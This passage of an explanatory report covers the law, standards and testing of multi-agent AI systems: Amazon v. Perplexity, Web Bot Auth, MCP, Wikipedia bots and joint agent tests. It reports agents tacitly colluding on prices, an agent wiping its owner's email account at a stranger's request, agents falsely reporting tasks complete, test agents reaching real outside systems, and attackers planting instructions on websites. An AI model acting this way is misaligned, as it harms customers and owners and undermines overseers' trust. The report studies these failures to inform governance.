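If the supplier's own computer accesses Amazon's, the court's reasoning would not protect the supplier in the same way. The case would look more like *Power Ventures*, where, according to Cooley, the defendant's systems acted directly on Facebook's platform rather than through a user's machine. A court could still decide that the user gains access and the supplier only provides a remote browser. But the supplier would be at much greater risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections.

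Even then, Amazon would have to prove the rest of its claim. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court also left open whether a supplier with more control over its agent might be accessing the website itself. An agent that runs on the user's computer but decides for itself when to shop could therefore be another difficult case.

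The distinction makes some sense in a law against breaking into computers, where it matters who went in, but it is a poor guide to how much trouble an agent causes. It also rewards suppliers for running agents on users' devices, where they are harder for a website to tell from people. Amazon may have made its accusation about Perplexity's servers to try to show that the Assistant doesn't always work as the appeals court believed. If those servers did contact Amazon directly, the August ruling would help Perplexity much less.

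### May a shop refuse a customer's agent?

Amazon argues that it should decide which companies do business in its store. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also said that Perplexity interfered with its efforts to manage security risks by hiding the agent. It complained that the agent made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add products to an existing delivery.

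Perplexity argues that people may choose their own tools, and it compared the Assistant to browser features that fill in a user's address or card number. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that users operate the tool.

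The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, and thought users who chose the Assistant would probably blame it rather than Amazon. The evidence about security was limited too. The court also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

Amazon's complaint about identification is stronger than its complaint about the shopping experience. Customers can put up with a clumsy agent, but they can't tell Amazon's security staff which of millions of visits come from agents. However, Perplexity had good reason to expect Amazon to block the Assistant if it identified itself. Amazon could answer that objection by promising not to block well-behaved agents that identify themselves, but it would have to give up some of the control it is suing to keep.

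### Contracts, blocking and trespass

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents use its store. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Constantin reports that Amazon alleged Muse didn't identify itself and apparently stored customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

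Amazon can also enforce its terms in court, since the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its contracts with users. LinkedIn succeeded this way in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, on the hacking claim. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

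Contracts work less well if only the customer has agreed to the terms. Amazon could sue the customer, but few shops want to sue their customers. It might instead sue the agent's supplier, claiming that the supplier interfered with the contract or accepted the terms itself. Goldman also worries that if courts enforce such terms strictly, people could break the law by accident unless they check the rules of every website they visit.

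Before AI agents, American websites often relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared online auctions sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. These were only about 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received, but a federal court ordered the company to stop, partly because others might do the same and together overload the system.

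Three years later, the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi*. A former employee had sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff. The court held that this was not trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Under that rule, one agent buying one kettle from Amazon probably isn't trespassing, even if Amazon has told it to stay off the site. A small shop whose server fails under agents' requests would have a better claim.

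A supplier may still have to face a lawsuit over a tool that has legitimate uses. In December 2026, a federal judge in New York largely refused to release Oxylabs, a Lithuanian data-scraping company, from a lawsuit by the discussion site Reddit. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that the judge did not accept that the company should be excused because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes.

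### Harm to an outsider

The person who lost their place on the gym's waiting list when an agent cancelled it had no contract with the agent's user or with the companies that made the agent. In the US, the CFAA would be little help to someone in that position, because a place in a class is worth far less than the law's $5,000 threshold. A court that followed *Amazon v. Perplexity* would also probably treat the user as the one who accessed the booking system if the agent ran on the user's own computer. But the user had only asked whether he could move up the list, so it would be hard to show that he intended any unauthorised access.

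The more natural claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit expressly left negligence claims open. The outsider could blame the user for the vague request, the supplier for an agent that experiments on other people's bookings, or the booking software's provider for not checking who was cancelling. A court could find all three partly at fault. Suppose an agent cancels a stranger's medical appointment and the delay causes $10,000 of harm. If a court put 20 percent of the fault on the user, 50 percent on the supplier and 30 percent on the provider, their shares would be $2,000, $5,000 and $3,000.

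The outsider would probably get no compensation for losing the gym place. US courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money or an opportunity and has suffered no injury or property damage. The gym can give the place back much more cheaply than a court can.

A company can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website and the person it misinformed was the airline's own customer, so the case doesn't settle how an agent's user and supplier should share responsibility towards a third party.

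Legal scholars have proposed adapting the rules for human agents. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), argues for treating AI systems similarly. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), note that many laws depend on a person's intent, which makes them hard to apply to software. They would judge the software's behaviour by an objective standard of care and hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible.

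An employer can train and supervise an employee, but the user of a shopping agent can do little more than word the request carefully. Strict liability would therefore make users pay for harm they could not have prevented. The supplier can change the agent for every user at once, so it makes sense for the supplier to pay when the agent does something its user neither asked for nor had reason to expect. A user who approved cancelling a stranger's place should pay for at least part of the harm.

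#### Outside the United States

Most of these rules are American, but the gym was in Melbourne. Australia's federal criminal code punishes people who knowingly access or change restricted data without authorisation. Data count as restricted only if an access control system protects them, so the booking software's missing check could matter. It could also matter that the user learned of the cancellation only afterwards, because the offence requires knowledge.

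In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. This could include a supplier whose servers direct a user's browser. But the Ninth Circuit considered only the user, even though California's law also covers people who cause access.

The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a defective product causes injuries, property damage or some kinds of data loss, its manufacturer has to pay, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The rules don't cover a lost place on a waiting list. The EU's top court ruled in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that a website's contract terms can restrict automated copying even from a database that copyright and database rights don't protect.

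### Harm that no agent would have caused alone

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Suppose a shop's server can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 30 operators' agents send it 50 per operator. The 1,500 requests take the server offline. If any one operator's agents had sent nothing, the server would still have received 1,450 requests and failed, so each operator can argue that its agents made no difference.

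This argument can fail in US courts, where many judges follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. This summary of the law treats each party as a cause if their actions together were enough to produce the harm, though a party whose contribution was trivial can escape liability. But the shop also has to show that each operator acted unreasonably, and 50 requests a minute may be reasonable on a quiet day.

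Older pollution cases suggest how courts could treat operators whose agents together overload a service. A factory owner who releases a little waste into a river may be acting reasonably if no other factory does so, but unreasonably if the owner knows that other factories have already brought the pollution close to a harmful level. If courts applied the same idea to agents, an operator would have a weak defence if its agents kept sending requests after the server had signalled them to slow down, and a much better one if they stopped at the first refusal.

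A different difficulty arises when the harm required every party's action. In the price-cut example from Xia and colleagues, two changes to a shop's software together left customers seeing the old, higher price. If two contractors' agents had made these changes, both would have caused the error, because it needed both changes to happen. But each change worked on its own, so perhaps neither contractor was careless. The shop would still have to refund its customers, and its best protection is a contract that makes someone responsible for testing the changes together.

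Even if all 30 operators are liable for the overloaded server, the shop has to find them. Suppose it lost $30,000 and can identify only three. If the law makes each operator pay only its own share, the shop gets $3,000. Under joint liability, which many American states have restricted, it could recover the whole amount from those three, who would then have to find the other 27 to recover their shares.

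## Identifying agents and setting rules for how they treat each other

If agents from 30 operators overload a shop's server and the shop can identify only three of the operators, the other 27 have little reason to be careful. But identification alone wouldn't tell their agents how to behave. A working set of rules for agents has to supply four things:

- who is acting, and for whom;
- a message format that everyone can read;
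- a way to decide who goes first when requests clash;
- a consequence for breaking the rules.

A gym could supply all four for its own waiting lists. Each member's agent logs in with a key tied to the membership, and the gym documents the commands for joining and leaving a list. Places go to members in the order they joined the list, and an agent that tries to cancel another member's place loses access for a month. Nobody runs the wider web the way the gym runs its waiting lists, and the technical standards for agents mostly cover identity and message formats.

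### How a signed web request works

Websites now recognise agents mainly by the name in their requests or by their internet addresses. Anyone can copy a name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. An agent could agree on a password with each website in advance, but not if it visits whatever site its user needs.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests instead. The proposal is part of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, uses the private key to sign requests, and publishes the other so that anyone can check the signatures.

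Suppose a shopping assistant from the company behind assistant.example requests the kettle page from shop.example. It adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request:

| Header | Contents in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address assistant.example | Where the shop can find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed items, a start and end time one minute apart, a fingerprint of the key, and the label "web-bot-auth" | How the shop can check the signature |
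| Signature | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

The shop's server then does the following:

1. It reads the address in the Signature-Agent header. If it has no recent copy of the keys published there, it fetches them over an encrypted connection.
2. It selects the key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It reconstructs the text that the assistant should have signed, using its own name, the assistant's address, and the times and fingerprint in the request.
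4. It uses the public key to check the signature against this text, and checks that the minute isn't over.
5. It applies the shop's own policy, such as a limit of 300 requests a minute for this company's assistants.

If the assistant company's website is down and the shop has no copy of the key, the shop can't check the signature on a request. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as unverified rather than as having an invalid signature.

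A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at assistant.example signed the text. It doesn't prove that the company is honest or that a user asked for the page, and it doesn't identify which user the company is acting for. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. If all of a company's users share a key, the shop can limit the company's total requests but can't set a limit per customer unless customers log in.

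At a minimum, the signature covers only the name of the website and the agent's own address, not the page it wants or the contents of an order. Anyone who sees the request can therefore reuse the signature for other requests to the same shop until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. If someone intercepted an order for one kettle and changed it to 100, the signature would still be valid. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, but an agent that places orders should also sign the page, the type of request and a fingerprint of the order's contents.

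A company can't immediately revoke a stolen key. It can remove the key from its directory, but websites may continue to accept it until their stored copies expire. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, those copies last up to a day.

The proposal, written by employees of Cloudflare and Google, isn't a standard yet. The version of 1 September 2026 is a working-group draft that expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The group is also considering a more private approach. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) gave each proposal 40 minutes. The two could coexist, since a news site may want to know which company is visiting, while a small shop may only care about the number of requests.

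### Standards for tools, agents and payments

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. MCP standardises how agents find and use tools. A restaurant's MCP server might list a tool called "change_booking", with a description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software sends a call with the booking number, the new time and the number of guests, and the server returns a result or an error. The server can also label a tool to show whether it only reads data, may destroy something or has any further effect when a call is repeated. These labels could warn an agent before it cancels a booking, but the specification requires the agent's software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

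Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, lets agents from different companies assign each other work. Each agent publishes an *agent card* that lists its skills and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and track the task's status, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected".

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, records what the user has approved. In its original version, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the user signs an approval. A user who will be away can sign limits in advance, such as one kettle for at most 50 by Friday. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can check whether the agent stayed within those limits.

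| Standard | Who is acting, and for whom? | Message format | Who goes first? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator's web address, but not the user | Only for signatures | No rule | None, but a service can limit or block an address |
| MCP | The user's account, if the server requires a login | Yes, between agents and tools | No rule | None |
| A2A | The agent card, and a login if required | Yes, between agents | No rule | None |
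| AP2 | The user's signed approval | Yes, for purchases | No rule | None, but signed evidence for disputes |

### A common format doesn't settle who goes first

Suppose the restaurant where Ana and Ben have their booking adopts MCP. Ana's assistant calls "change_booking" with six people at 8:00. A moment later, Ben's assistant, still working from the old booking, calls it with eight people at 7:00. Both calls are valid, so the server carries out both, and Ana loses her change as before. MCP numbers requests so that software can match each one with its reply, but the numbers don't put two agents' requests in order. The restaurant could prevent the lost change with version numbers, which MCP can carry but doesn't require.

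A2A would let the two assistants talk to each other, but it has no rule for which of them gives way. They might work that out in conversation, as the dining philosophers did when they had three rounds of messages. AP2 doesn't help when two agents want the last kettle, because both users' approvals can be valid.

The shop has to decide which agent gets the kettle, since both orders go through its server, and "first come, first served" isn't precise enough. Suppose one agent puts the kettle in its basket at 12:00:00 and pays at 12:00:40, while another pays at 12:00:20. The first agent gets the kettle if a basket reserves the product, but the second gets it if only payment counts. Either rule is fine if the agents know it beforehand. The shop should also use its own clock, because the sender chooses the start time in a signed request and could backdate it.

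### Infrastructure for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents to behave well isn't enough, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. They propose shared systems outside the agents, some of which would fill the gaps these standards leave.

One proposal for establishing who is acting is to link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate links a car to its owner. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID, which any helpers it starts would share. If one agent divides a harmful task among ten helpers, investigators could trace all ten back to it. Certificates could state which tools an agent can use or how it handles confidential data.

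An agent needs to know what each person is allowed to ask of it, as well as who they are. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an agent called Ash, whose owner was a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email account and lost access to it. Natalie hadn't used a false identity, but she had no authority over Chris's agent.

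Chan and colleagues discuss *commitment devices*, which make agents keep their promises and could enforce the order in which they agree to act. For example, two agents could each pay a deposit to a neutral party, and an agent that broke the agreement would lose its deposit. The agents would still have to agree on an order first. Services could also create a separate channel for agents, with higher request limits to attract them, and close it in an emergency without shutting out people.

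Chan and colleagues' proposals for dealing with harm include reports from agents that notice other agents misbehaving, and *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions. Rollbacks could make people careless. If a shop always reverses an assistant's mistaken orders for free, the assistant's user has less reason to check them. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which the user pays part of the cost.

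#### Exposing users

A record of everything an agent does under one ID could reveal a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked records to find valuable targets, learn which websites the targets' agents visit and plant harmful instructions there. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and reveal it only in certain cases, such as a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. This would keep the name from websites in most cases, but a leak at the intermediary could still expose it.

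#### Shutting out rivals

A large company could refuse to recognise IDs from competing systems, or prevent its agents from using their reputations elsewhere. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Web Bot Auth avoids part of the problem because any operator can publish a key on its own website without anyone's permission. But each website still decides which agents to admit, and many small websites will probably leave that decision to the company that filters their traffic. This could give a few such companies a lot of power over new agents.

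A bad system can also be hard to replace once everyone uses it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that internet providers use to tell each other where to send traffic. The protocol doesn't verify what providers claim, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site offline worldwide. A version that verifies these claims has been slow to spread.

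#### Missing the agents that most need watching

Someone who wants an agent to misbehave won't sign its requests. Meunier and Major accept this, and say their protocol is for honest agents to identify themselves to websites. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again with another.

A missing signature is only weak evidence that a visitor is abusive, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits from people and 1,000 from agents, and 50 of the agent visits are abusive. If nobody signs, 0.45 percent of the unsigned visits are abusive. If 80 percent of the honest agents start signing, the figure rises only to 0.49 percent. Signatures are more useful for deciding which agents to trust. The shop can give new addresses a low request limit and raise it after a few weeks of good behaviour, so an operator that abandons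 its address loses the higher limit.

Certificates can even attract untrustworthy agents. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. Applicants whom people would otherwise distrust benefit most from a certificate, so certifiers need to be willing to refuse them.

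Chan and colleagues point out that IDs and communication protocols depend on wide adoption, while rollbacks help even if few operators use them. An operator with a small budget should probably start with rollbacks.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has had rules for automated editors for about two decades. On the English edition, someone who wants to run a bot first describes what it will do, how often it will edit and why other editors want the work done. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, discusses the request and usually orders a short trial, often of around 50 edits. The group approves the bot only for the task described, so its operator has to apply again before giving it another.

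A bot must have its own account and explain its edits in short summaries. The policy's suggested rate for non-urgent work is about one edit every ten seconds. The operator must repair any damage, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. When two bots' tasks conflict, their operators can discuss it publicly, and editors settle it by consensus. The rules provide everything on the earlier list, although people make most of the decisions.

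Tsvetkova and colleagues' 2017 study is weaker evidence against this arrangement than it seemed. It found that over ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted each other an average of 105 times per bot, compared with about three times for human editors. Some of that gap is unsurprising because bots make far more edits than people. GroupLens raised a more serious problem, which is that a revert need not be a conflict.

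Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the question later that year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They read the bots' edit summaries and the discussions around them, then used patterns in the summaries to sort the reverts by type. They found that most of the reverts were routine work, and often cooperative.

Redirects, which send readers from one title to another, show how bots can revert each other without being in conflict. Suppose "Tea kettle" redirects to "Kettle", and editors rename that article "Kettle (appliance)". A bot updates the redirect to the new title. If the editors later restore the old title, another bot changes the redirect back. The second change counts as a revert, but both bots did what the editors wanted. Only a small share of the reverts between bots came from real conflicts.

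Wikipedia is encouraging evidence that rules can keep many automated editors from interfering with each other, but its bots do narrow tasks that volunteers can examine beforehand, while a language-model agent may do something different every time. Reviewing 10,000 new agent tasks a day at ten minutes each would take a platform about 208 full-time reviewers. It would be more practical for the platform to approve an operator's software once, limit what that software can do, and require a new review when the operator adds a dangerous tool. Wikipedia's requirement that bots use separate accounts and explain each change needs no reviewers, and would have helped Anthropic's agents in the three-language dispute.

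### Conventions that language models form by themselves

Groups of agents can also develop rules without anyone writing them down. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of at least 24. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice, and both gained points if the names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent games and didn't know they belonged to a larger group, but the group still settled on one name.

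A name with a small lead can become a convention. If 60 percent of a group uses one name and 40 percent uses another, an agent that picks the more common name matches its partner 60 percent of the time. Agents that learn from their successes will then use that name more often, which raises its success rate further.

Groups often favoured certain names even when individual agents with no history showed no preference between them. The researchers also added agents that always used a name other than the group's convention. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that name. The number needed ranged from a few percent of the group to more than half, depending on the model and the existing convention. An operator with many such agents on a shared platform might therefore be able to impose a convention that suits its own agents.

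The experiment is good evidence that agents can agree on things like file names or message formats, where they all gain from matching and the choice of option matters little. Deciding who goes first is harder because one agent has to wait. If agents adopted the convention that the lower account number goes first, newcomers would always have to wait for older agents, so they would have a reason to break it.

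### When agents' own rules harm others

Agents can follow a convention that benefits them but harms everyone else. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, sellers who each paid a wholesale price of 10 matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny, even though they had no private channel for communicating.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. Suppose four of them charge 15, pay 10 for each item and share 100 customers equally per round, so each earns 125. A seller that lowers its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 499 that round. But the others see the new price, and if they respond by selling at cost from then on, the first seller earns nothing more. At 15, it would have earned 500 over four rounds, so a seller that plans at least that far ahead does better by keeping its price the same.

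Matching prices don't prove collusion, though, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely. Those prices would be close to 10. Anthropic describes the behaviour in runs without a private channel as collusion but doesn't report the price level in those runs. A marketplace that wants to detect collusion needs to compare prices with costs. It can't rely on banning private messages to prevent collusion, and hiding public prices would make it harder for customers to find a bargain.

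Rules meant to benefit a group of agents can fail if the agents are too alike. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

### Noticing when a source lies

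Rules that agents make by talking also depend on whether they can tell who is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an agent that compared them carefully could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

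Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose well about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Real liars may be harder to catch than the scripted scout because they can save their lies for the decisions that matter most.

Making agents more suspicious could lead them to reject accurate information from other agents. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To choose correctly, a group had to believe a lone dissenter,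 which suspicious agents would be less willing to do.

Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source, and that agents lack the reputations and courts that help people decide whom to believe. A lasting reputation could make dishonest agents easier to detect. Suppose a scout lies in 5 percent of its reports and other scouts expose every lie. It has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten reports without a lie, so a listener with no earlier record will often have no reason to doubt it. Over 100 reports, the chance is only 0.6 percent. Agents can use that longer record only if they recognise the scout when they meet it again, which is the purpose of signed identities.

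### Who should set the rules?

Agents can settle details among themselves quickly, and they know more about their tasks than any outsider does. But Anthropic's sellers show why agents alone should not set rules that also affect customers or other outsiders.

A platform can decide who goes first and enforce its decision immediately, because every request passes through its software. But it also has its own interests. Amazon, for instance, earns money from advertisements, which agents don't look at. And if every platform writes its own rules, an agent that visits 50 shops has to follow 50 different sets of rules.

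Standards bodies can reduce that burden. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a common format in which an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A shop could then compare the agent's behaviour with what its operator stated. But following a standard is voluntary, and this draft doesn't specify what happens to an agent whose behaviour doesn't match.

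Governments can impose penalties that apply across platforms, but their first steps have been milder. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities are agents' identity, authorisation and security. Including authorisation is useful because a signed web request doesn't establish it. However, companies generally don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires it.

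The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. It recommends action in five areas:

- identifying agents through standard IDs and registries;
- testing how they behave around other systems;
- monitoring them continuously and containing problems automatically;
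- reporting incidents;
- encouraging good behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

Identification and incentives correspond to two of the four things a set of rules needs. None of the five areas covers who goes first, which makes sense because a restaurant and a power grid need different answers. The memo leaves much of the assignment of these tasks for later. The foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, covers who is best placed to do each one.

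Countries that set national rules will also encounter agents from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* uses maritime law, where countries have agreed on duties to cooperate, as a model and suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point. But ships are much easier to inspect than agents, and an operator can move an agent to a server in another country within minutes.

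#### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller want governments to keep a register of important automated systems, stating what each one does, where it operates and who controls it. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so the register could leave out the details and cover only systems above a certain size or level of risk. Small companies could consult it without having to register their own systems. A government could start with its own systems.

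They also propose licences for people or companies that develop or deploy such systems. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe deployment, and could lose the licence if their system caused harm. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk fields, since they would cost relatively little. That position is hard to accept if "deploy" includes everyone who asks an assistant to book a gym class. A licence makes more sense for companies that release agents for others to use, because these companies can change how thousands of agents behave.

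Chiodo and Müller argue that partial measures are worthwhile, calculating that dealing with 70 percent of systems would deal with 91 percent of their collisions. Only 9 percent of possible pairs (0.3 × 0.3) would consist of two systems from the remaining 30 percent. This assumes that a collision is harmless as long as one of the two systems behaves well. That was true of the two booksellers, since the price stopped climbing when one of them switched off its pricing rule.

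Other rules work only if both sides follow them. If 70 percent of agents adopt a convention for who gives way, both agents will know it in only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of meetings. At 10 percent adoption, a convention that needs both agents covers 1 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for a measure that needs only one. Protections that work from one side, such as the restaurant's version numbers, will therefore achieve much more than conventions while few agents follow any common standard.

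## Testing many agents together and stopping them when they go wrong

Testing each agent alone won't show an operator whether its version numbers, queues and procedure for disputes work together. Suppose the kitchenware shop tests its pricing agent on a fresh copy of the shop's software. The agent reads a price, thinks for three minutes and saves a new one. Nobody else changes anything in those three minutes, so the agent passes every time and the test can't reveal a lost update.

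*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists conflict, deadlock, duplication and delay among the failures that agents can produce together even if each behaves acceptably alone, and concludes that single-agent tests can't generally predict them. But a joint test can mislead, because an agent that fails in a group might also have failed alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, describes 6 evaluations that included a comparable run without interaction between agents and 15 that did not. Those 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether the interaction made it worse.

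### Setting up a joint test

The shop needs a test copy of everything its agents share, with the real software, permissions and request limits. The customers should be invented, the payment system should move no money, and the mail server should keep every email instead of sending it. Axios and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) report that agents under test reached the systems of real outside organisations in 2026. The test environment must therefore be isolated. It should have no route to the internet and no working passwords for real accounts, and the agents should have no access to the software that enforces this isolation. The tester should also wipe all storage between runs so agents can't leave messages for later ones.

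The test can then proceed as follows:

1. Run each agent alone, to learn which failures need no other agent.
2. Run the agents together with compatible instructions. If one has to cut a price of 100 by 10 percent and another has to add 5, the result should be 95 or 94.50.
3. Give them incompatible instructions, such as matching a competitor's price of 85 and never selling below 90. No price is correct here. The agents should stop and ask the owner, and the tester should write that down as the expected result before the run.
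4. Vary the number of agents while keeping the capacity fixed, since a company's servers won't multiply with its agents.
5. Vary the models. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, while a mixed group may include one agent that refuses every compromise.
6. Include a service that makes no provision for agents, such as a copy of a small supplier's ordering page with its usual limits and flaws. Simulated human customers should use it at the same time, so the tester can see whether they still get through.
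7. Cause ordinary faults. The tester can lose the reply to an order, or crash an agent while it holds a reservation.

The wording of the instructions also affects test results. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that agents contacted other agents only when their task explicitly told them to, even though they had a directory of the others. If the test instructions mention the other agents and the instructions used in deployment don't, the test will make coordination look better than it is.

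The shop can't copy its competitors' websites in full, so it may have to simulate them. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a test environment with 30 services and 914 tools in which a language model writes every service's replies. Testers don't have to build the services, but the invented replies may not reproduce a real server's timing, request limits or missing checks. The simulation is therefore probably better at revealing harmful plans than lost updates.

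### What to measure

Four measures cover most of the conflicts described so far:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions undone by others | Changes that another party reversed or overwrote, divided by all changes | Routine corrections look like conflicts |
| Requests refused | Refused requests, divided by all requests | An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score |
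| Time to settle a dispute | Time from the first reversal until the disputed item stays the same and no agent is still trying to change it | An average of settled disputes hides the unsettled ones |
| Irreversible effects on outsiders | Number of actions that nobody can undo and that affect someone no agent was acting for | A stray email counts as much as a cancelled medical appointment |

Suppose the agents make 400 changes in a run and undo 22 of each other's. A reviewer finds that 10 of the 22 reversals were routine, as most reversals between Wikipedia's bots are. The other 12 are 3 percent of the 400 changes.

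A tester who counts refused requests should also count completed jobs. In the Anthropic run with 2.4 million job requests, the queue refused more than 99.99 percent of them. An agent that made no requests would have had no refusals, but it would also have completed no jobs.

Testers should report the median time to settle a dispute, counting the disputes still unsettled when the run ends, and should list those unsettled disputes alongside it. Suppose three disputes take 4, 6 and 9 minutes, and two are still going on when the run ends after four hours, as happened in dozens of runs of the three-language dispute. The average for the settled disputes is about 6 minutes, which makes the group look faster than it was. The median for all five is 9 minutes.

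All these numbers should come from the services' own records, because agents' reports aren't reliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which an agent reset its owner's email account, Shapira and colleagues observed several agents reporting a task as complete when the system showed that it wasn't.

### Three tests with many agents

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and found at least ten serious security breaches. The agents complied with most requests from strangers that didn't look openly harmful.

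Several of the failures involved shared resources or more than one agent. An email server stopped working after a researcher sent ten large attachments. One agent read its own messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare. Another passed on, without being asked, a set of rules that an outsider could secretly edit. But agents also helped each other. One warned another that a researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and the second agreed to refuse in future. The researchers could not find this new policy in the second agent's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

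The study was designed to find examples, so it doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and agents with different owners were never given incompatible tasks. The agents also ran on OpenClaw, software that isn't meant for several users at once, and their setup didn't follow its security advice. A carefully configured agent might do better, though many owners probably ignore the same advice.

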